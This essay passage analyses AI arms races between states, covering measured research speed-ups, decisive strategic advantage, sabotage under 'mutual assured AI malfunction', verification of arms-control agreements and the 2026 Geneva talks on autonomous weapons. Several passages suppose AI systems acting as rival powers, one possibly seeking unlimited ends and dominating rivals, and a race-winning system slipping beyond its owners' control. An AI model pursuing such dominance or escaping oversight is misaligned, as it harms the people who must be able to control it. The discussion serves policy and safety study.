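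How much AI speeds up research also depends on which tasks it speeds up. Suppose researchers spend half their time on tasks with checkable answers, such as coding, and half on judgement, such as choosing what to study. If AI made the checkable half instantaneous, research would go only twice as fast. Going faster would require AI to supply judgement too, and it was still weak at that in November 2026. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The same update found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, which is very fast but would leave the ratio between rivals fixed.

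Google, a second leading developer, came to a different conclusion. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant acceleration of the AI research process from start to finish. AI had automated some parts of the work, but people were still involved. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement*, however, reported that by the end of November Google DeepMind was crediting Gemini's progress partly to recursive self-improvement, and that AI agents controlled some of the computing resources used to develop new versions.

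The two companies may have measured different things, or Google's position may have changed within weeks. If the contrast was real, it would matter for a race, because a developer that makes two years of progress every year gains a year on a rival still moving at the old pace each year the difference lasts. But such differences have tended not to last, because competitors notice what works.

### One winner or several

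The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for a single winner in *Superintelligence* (2014). The winner would hold a *decisive advantage*, a lead large enough to disarm or dominate every rival. Bostrom argues that whether anyone gets one depends on how long the explosion takes compared with the leader's head start over the next project. If the head start is several months and the explosion takes a few weeks, the leader finishes before the next project's explosion begins. If the explosion takes decades, many projects go through it together.

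In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe how supporters of racing expect such a lead to turn into power. In their view, machines that can do nearly all work would speed up the economy and technology of the first country to have them, and its economic superiority would then become military superiority. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning would allow complete domination. They add that the competition is a race only because the prospect of a decisive advantage gives it a finish line. People don't usually speak of a race for national income, since a country that falls behind can catch up later.

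The nearest historical test is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted from 1945 to 1949. Some people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, wanted the United States to use this long lead to force the Soviet Union into an agreement. It didn't, partly because in 1948 it had only about 50 bombs, which might not have been enough to win a war against a country with a huge army in the middle of Europe. American leaders also had little wish to start another war. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would be less likely to hold back, because it might have no limit to what it wanted, would not depend on reluctant subordinates, and could be surer of the result. Whether its wants would be unlimited depends on its goals, which nobody knows.

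Theft shortened the American nuclear monopoly. The first Soviet bomb was a close copy of an American one, based partly on drawings from spies. A trained AI model is much easier to steal than a bomb because it is a set of files. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites analysts who expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. But a thief would still need enough computing power to run the model, and the stolen version would be older than the owner's latest.

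Manufacturing is a harder obstacle for the leader. Rendall and colleagues note the sceptics' point that even the best ideas have to go through procurement and production. A new missile defence design protects nobody until someone builds it, and by then the rival may have the same design.

Suppose the rival is five months behind, as in Chalmers's example, and each side starts building as soon as it has the design. If the number of weapons doubles every year, the leader will have about a third more than the rival. In Fearon's model of arming, the leader could not attack successfully with that lead if attackers needed 1.5 times as many weapons as defenders. If automated factories could double the number every month, the leader would have about 32 times as many as the rival. A decisive advantage in physical weapons therefore depends at least as much on how fast machines can build factories as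 on how fast they can improve themselves.

Cyberattacks need no factories, so they are the most likely way for a leader to turn a short lead in intelligence into a lasting one. The leader could, for example, disable its rival's data centres to stop it from catching up. Disarming a nuclear power is harder, because submarines can hide in the ocean and missiles can carry cheap decoys. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could find missile submarines or make an impenetrable missile shield, but Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's efforts.

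On present evidence, several rivals seem more likely than a single winner, at least in the early years, because the measured speed-up is modest and factories are slow. That would change quickly if AI began to supply judgement as well as code, or if robots could build most of what a factory needs.

### Sabotage by the side that is behind

A state that believed a rival was close to a decisive advantage might attack before finding out whether that was true. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the dangers of racing, and think it especially likely if the leader cannot credibly promise not to dominate others. The rival's growth in power would be the kind of sudden shift that leads rational parties to fight.

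*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, predicts that if one state makes a bid for AI dominance, its rivals will sabotage the project but stop short of war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Rivals might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil the training of new models, go on to attack power stations, and finally bomb data centres, which are large, hard to hide and easy to damage. Since every major power could do this, none should expect to win by racing. The three think the great powers are already in this position.

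MAIM is a prediction that a trailing state would attack, and the attack would have to come at the right time. In Chalmers's example, the leader is only 22 percent ahead after two years, with two years left. When it is twice as capable as its rival, about five months are left. When it is 12 times as capable and nobody could doubt the lead, two weeks are left. A rival that wanted time to prepare would have to attack in response to a fairly small lead, and AI companies have gained and lost leads of that size many times.

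It would also have to measure that lead from outside. Critics such as Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), doubt that states could see enough of each other's progress. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, with the company's help, and its estimates still ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at released models could have argued that there was one jump and no lasting speed-up. The unreleased models made that argument much harder to maintain. A foreign government without inside access might miss a real explosion or imagine a false one, as Britain imagined a speed-up in German shipyards in 1909.

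Defenders of the idea can answer that uncertainty also deters. A leader that doesn't know what will provoke an attack may stay well away from anything that might. This argument works for a cautious leader, but it is less convincing for one that fears its rival is about to pull ahead, because holding back also looks dangerous.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence also makes MAIM look stronger than it is. A nuclear power that attacks another risks losing its cities, which is deterrence by punishment. A country that pushes ahead in AI risks only the failure of its project, which is deterrence by denial, and it can start the project again. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges. Iran replaced them and later installed many more. If sabotage delayed an AI project by six months, a leader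 that was five months ahead would be one month behind. It would then have the same reason to sabotage its rival, and the two might delay each other for years or escalate to bombing.

Precedents give limited support to the idea that trailing states attack. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, but both times it was a nuclear power striking a weaker country. Attacking a stronger one is more dangerous. The Soviet Union was the trailing state in 1945 and had good reason to fear the American bomb, but it had no practical way to destroy the American programme. It spied on the programme and built its own bomb instead. China today has an option that Stalin lacked, because it could reach American data centres, at least with missiles and cyberattacks. But it would be attacking a country with thousands of nuclear warheads.

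Fear of the leader could start a war whether or not a threat of sabotage would stop the leader. Rendall and colleagues observe that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quicker to shoot in a crisis. Moltke at least based his fear of the army Russia would have by 1917 on laws that Russia had passed and railways it was planning, whereas a government that feared an intelligence explosion might have only a graph as evidence.

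Sabotage would work differently if the machines themselves were the rivals. A state's AI project is vulnerable because it needs one large group of data centres to train its next model. A machine with copies in many countries might be almost impossible to destroy, but it would have the same weakness whenever it had to gather enough computing power in one place to build a successor. It would therefore be easiest to attack just before it reached its greatest power, and a rival machine would be able to predict this from its own experience.

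## Whether a race between machines could be limited by agreement

Rivals that can sabotage each other's projects and sink each other's fleets could both gain by agreeing to build less. States have seldom made such agreements. Coe and Dalton mention only two periods, between the world wars and at the start of the Cold War, when the leading powers tried to limit arms of all kinds. Narrower treaties on battleships and nuclear missiles lasted for a time, but most states can arm as much as they like.

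### Why agreements are rare

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the difficulty lies in inspection. A state will not limit its arms unless it can check that its rival is doing the same, but an inspection thorough enough to catch cheating may also show the inspecting state where to attack. When no inspection is both thorough enough to be useful and limited enough to be safe, the two sides keep arming even though both would prefer a deal. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq after 1991, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. Together these cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries.

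In 1991 the United Nations ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Iraq destroyed most of its banned weapons that year but obstructed the inspectors for years afterwards. Saddam Hussein later told American interrogators that he had not wanted Iran to see how weak Iraq was. He also had reason to think that inspections helped his enemies, because American intelligence agencies used them to spy on his security forces, and the United States and Britain bombed some of those forces in December 1998. Iraq no longer had the banned weapons when the United States invaded to remove them in 2003.

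Satellites made it easier to verify arms agreements during the Cold War because they could photograph a country's weapons without its permission. The photographs showed how many missile silos and submarines a country had, but not how many warheads each missile carried. This is one reason SALT I limited launchers but not warheads.

### Which weapons are easiest to limit

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe ask why states have managed to limit some technologies and not others. They compare technologies on two scales. One is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, which determines how much inspectors need to see. The other is how widely the technology has spread through the economy and the armed forces, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors will learn.

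A made-up example shows how the two scales combine. Suppose a limit would save each side 10. A side that cheats gains 20 if inspectors miss it and loses 30 if they catch it, so cheating doesn't pay once the chance of getting caught is above 40 percent. Getting above that chance takes 4 visits if the weapon looks military and 8 if it looks civilian. Each visit exposes secrets worth 1 if the technology has its own sites and 2 if it is mixed in with everything else. The secrets exposed are therefore worth 4 in total if the weapon looks military and the technology has its own sites, 8 if only one of these is true, and 16 if neither is. The total exceeds the 10 that the limit saves only in the last case.

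The table gives rough positions for four technologies.

| | Mostly at separate sites | Spread through the economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Military version easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles | Battleships |
| **Military version looks civilian** | Biological weapons in 1972 | AI software |

Shipyards and steelworks served the whole economy, but a battleship was easy to tell from a merchant ship and took years to build. Long-range missiles were once harder to classify, because the rockets that carried warheads also launched satellites. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe describe how this changed. By the 1970s the superpowers were putting their missiles in hardened underground silos to survive an attack, while civilian launchers stayed above ground and used liquid fuel. Together these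 choices made missiles easier to count, though neither had anything to do with arms control.

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the bottom right of such a table, which they call the "dead zone" for arms control. They therefore reject an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Its inspectors learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft by visiting a power plant, whereas inspectors of an AI model might need to see its code, its training data and how the armed forces use it. On most of eight dimensions, Dasdan also rates AI as harder to control than the weapons covered by successful arms agreements, though these ratings are judgements.

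### The Soviet biological programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons but set up no inspections. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official texts, greatly expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing. Much of the programme was under Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and medicines. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people.

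In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said that Soviet scientists had assumed the Americans were cheating too, although the United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969.

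Inspections might not have solved the problem. In 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit each other's sites, but Russia kept its military laboratories closed, and the visits ended within a few years. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the convention, arguing that it would expose commercial secrets and research on defences without catching cheats.

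### What inspectors could count

Military AI is harder still to inspect because software can change after the inspectors leave. A remotely piloted attack drone already has a camera, an engine, explosives and often a small computer. A software update that let the computer choose targets would turn the drone into an autonomous weapon without changing anything visible. Even a drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which seems to need a human pilot, could have a program at the other end instead.

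Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to blur other differences between civilian and military machines. An uncrewed warship needs no cabins, so a cargo ship that steers itself could carry hidden missiles without looking any different. They think AI could cut the time needed to turn civilian drones into military ones from months to hours.

Cheating on battleship limits was slow, so a rival that noticed it had time to respond. Because a software update could make a whole fleet of drones autonomous in a day, a sensible agreement would count every armed drone as autonomous. START I set a precedent by counting a fixed number of warheads for each missile of a given type, whatever it actually carried.

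Counting is realistic for uncrewed warships, jet aircraft and large long-range drones. It would not work for the small attack drones that Russia and Ukraine make by the million, because workshops can assemble them from parts sold to hobbyists.

Only a few factories make the most advanced computer chips, and training the largest AI models takes huge data centres that satellites can easily see. But a program that recognises tanks can run on a cheap chip inside a drone. A limit on large data centres could slow the development of the most capable systems, but it would do little to restrict drones that choose their own targets.

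### Proposals for checking compliance

*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Megan Lamberth and Paul Scharre, discusses intrusive inspections, limits on the physical features of weapons, rules for observable behaviour, and restrictions on computing hardware. Other researchers have developed some of these ideas in more detail.

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed in 2013 that each country's armed forces keep a sealed record of every strike, including what the operator saw and ordered. The country would compute a short code from each record and hand over only the code. If investigators later asked about a strike, the country would have to produce a record that matched the code, so it could not rewrite the record after handing over the code. This would not prevent a country from faking the record at the start or never making one.

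In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips used to train large AI models occasionally save a snapshot of the model. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips, and the developer would have to show that each snapshot came from a training run it had declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent checks, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. Many of these tools have not yet been built or properly tested, and the paper considers only systems that use thousands of high-end chips.

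Vaynman and Volpe prefer making military AI easier to recognise to limiting AI in general. They suggest that a "cartel" of leading states and companies should require AI in weapons to run on separate networks or distinct hardware, or to carry a technical marker. Companies might join to win government contracts or to keep access to markets. But a cheat would leave the marker off, so the cartel would also need a way to find unmarked weapons.

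| Check | What it could detect | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Counting vehicles and factories** | A build-up of warships, aircraft or large drones | Small drones, and new software in any of them |
| **Sealed strike records** | A known strike that no operator ordered | Faked or missing records, and preparations in peacetime |
| **Monitoring chips and data centres** | Large secret training runs | Small models, and copies of models already trained |
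| **Inspecting code** | Forbidden functions in the version shown | Later updates, and behaviour that nobody can read from the code |
| **Military markers** | Marked systems where they should not be | Weapons without markers |

Rendall and colleagues suggest that very capable AI could help monitor arms agreements. Like the inspecting copies in Clifton's proposal, a program could report only whether a rival's weapons broke the rules, then erase everything else it had collected.

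Nuclear scientists have tried something similar. Since the 1990s they have built devices that measure a warhead's radiation and show only a green or red light, so that inspectors learn nothing about the warhead's design. But the host fears the device will leak secrets, and the inspectors fear the host has rigged it. A program complicated enough to judge military software would be much harder for both sides to trust than a radiation detector.

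If the machines themselves were the parties to an agreement, they would face the same conflict when reading each other's code, because the code that proves a machine's good intentions is also the code an attacker would most like to study.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In September 2026 they agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (Geo News, 2026).

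The convention's Review Conference met that November. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged it to move towards a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", as Deen (2026) reported in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reported that around 100 countries supported binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

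At about two in the morning on the last night of the conference, the draft committed the parties to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia objected both to "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention had been removed. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the news agencies also describe the result as weakened. The parties will work on an instrument until 2028, and they have not decided whether it will be binding.

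The Swiss chair called this a significant achievement. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, was less pleased, saying "technology is moving faster than diplomacy" (Associated Press, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, 2026).

Votes in the UN General Assembly, whose resolutions on such matters are not binding, show how isolated the opponents are.

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstained |
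|---|---|---|---|
| **Autonomous weapons, 2024** | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| **Autonomous weapons, 2025** | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| **Military AI, 2025** | 167 | 5 | 5 |

The 2025 figures come from the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) and a UN summary of the session. The resolution on autonomous weapons warned of "an emerging arms race", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

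Most of the countries central to such a race have not voted with the majority in the UN General Assembly. In 2024 Russia voted against the resolution on autonomous weapons, while China, India, Israel, Türkiye and Ukraine abstained, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). The United States did not oppose that resolution, but in 2025 it joined Russia in voting against the resolution on military AI. The Assembly also demanded human control of nuclear command systems in 2025. Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes this as the Assembly's first attempt to address AI in those systems.

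Supporters could write a treaty elsewhere, without the countries that object. Governments did this with landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. Most countries joined the landmine treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never did. In 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared Russia. Poland and the Baltic states had also abstained in the 2024 vote on autonomous weapons.

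Even a successful treaty of this kind might not slow an arms race much. The talks are mainly about protecting civilians and keeping people responsible for the use of force. A country could follow strict rules about which targets its machines may attack and still build as many machines as it liked.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. It was a policy statement, not a treaty, and provided no way to verify compliance. It also covered only the decision to launch and not the warning systems, where the false alarms of the Cold War began.

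After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. In its account of that meeting, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

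American officials described a broader agreement. Trump said the two leaders had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he did not say what they were. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But no written statement released after the talks included that commitment, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

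An officer who approves every shot is "involved" in the decision, but so is one who switches on a ship's automatic defences and leaves them running. In 2022 China proposed banning only autonomous weapons with a list of extreme features, including being impossible to stop once started. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so the ban would barely restrict them. A spoken promise of human control could be just as easy to keep if switching a weapon on counts as involvement.

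### Rules for encounters and pauses

Some agreements need no inspectors because each side can see whether the other is keeping them. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement after years of dangerous manoeuvres by their warships. It required captains to keep their distance, to signal what they were doing, and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns at the other's ships. The two navies met every year to review complaints. The agreement did not limit either side's fleet, and it stayed in force after the Soviet Union collapsed.

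Scharre and Michael Horowitz proposed a similar agreement for autonomous craft in *AI and International Stability* (2021). The agreement could require these craft to follow standard rules for avoiding collisions, signal when they had no crew, and stay out of certain areas. Programs might follow such rules more consistently than aggressive young captains did. They would also need a clear rule for cases the agreement did not cover, and the safest would usually be to move away and call a person.

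Governments could also agree that no automatic response may be larger than the attack that set it off. If every response were at most 80 percent as large as the last one, the whole exchange could never exceed five times the size of the first attack. If every response were 20 percent larger than the last, the exchange would keep growing until people stopped it or the weapons ran out. A state could benefit from adopting this rule even if its rival did not, though it would be safer if both did.

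Warring armies have no equivalent of a stock exchange, which can halt trading for everyone at once, so each side must be able to see whether the other is keeping to a pause. An agreement might, for example, require both sides to pull their swarms back 20 kilometres after a clash and keep them there for six hours. Radar would show whether they had done so.

Opinions differ on whether a pause in developing AI would help. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when states know little about each other's progress. A pause could make that period longer. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, thinks speed is the greater danger because it leads rivals to cut corners on safety. A pause could answer both concerns if it included inspections, since each side would learn more about the other while it waited.

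### Whether restraint rewards cheats

Many defence officials think that agreements mainly restrain the countries that keep their word, and there is some historical evidence for this view. Democracies find it harder to hide a large programme than the Soviet Union did, so a weak treaty may restrict them more. Between the wars the United States let its navy fall below the size the treaties allowed, while Japan built up to its limits. In 1936 the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* had to enter a British dock at Gibraltar for repairs, and the British discovered that it was well over the treaty weight limit, but Italy faced no serious consequences.

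On this view, a state is safer if it is strong enough that nobody dares to attack it. Karl Mueller, also in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, points out that deterrence usually works, since hostile states are common and wars between them are rare. Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s in return for security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, but Russia later invaded, so Ukrainians have good reason to doubt that a promise about drones would protect them.

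But cheating matters only if it brings a useful advantage before the other side can respond. The *Gorizia*'s extra weight did not change the balance of power in the Mediterranean, and Coe and Dalton judge that countries generally kept to the naval treaties in peacetime. The Soviet biological programme was a much worse violation, yet it gave the Soviet Union no safe way to attack a nuclear-armed country.

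How long cheating stays hidden also matters. Suppose each side gets a benefit of 3 a year from mutual restraint and 1 from mutual arming, while a side that cheats gets 5 a year until it is discovered. If each year counts nine-tenths as much as the one before, cheating yields more than restraint only if it stays secret for at least seven years. The Soviet programme stayed largely secret for about fifteen years. Inspectors who could find such a programme within two or three years would remove the advantage of cheating, even if they missed it at first.

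This reasoning fails if the cheat can win a war before its rival finds out. A secret software update to a huge fleet of drones might make that possible, at least against a neighbour with little else to defend it. For such a country, an agreement that limited only autonomy would be a poor substitute for weapons. An agreement that limited the number of large machines, and left both sides able to survive a surprise attack, would be much less risky.

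Strength also has limits as a policy. Mueller notes that threats of punishment require forces that can attack, which may create a security dilemma. Spreading out data centres, repairing networks quickly and tracing cyberattacks to their source avoid this problem because they make a country safer without threatening anyone. They also don't depend on a rival's promise. Rendall and colleagues add that people could lose control of the system that wins a race to superintelligence, and a stronger army would not deter a system already beyond its owners' control.
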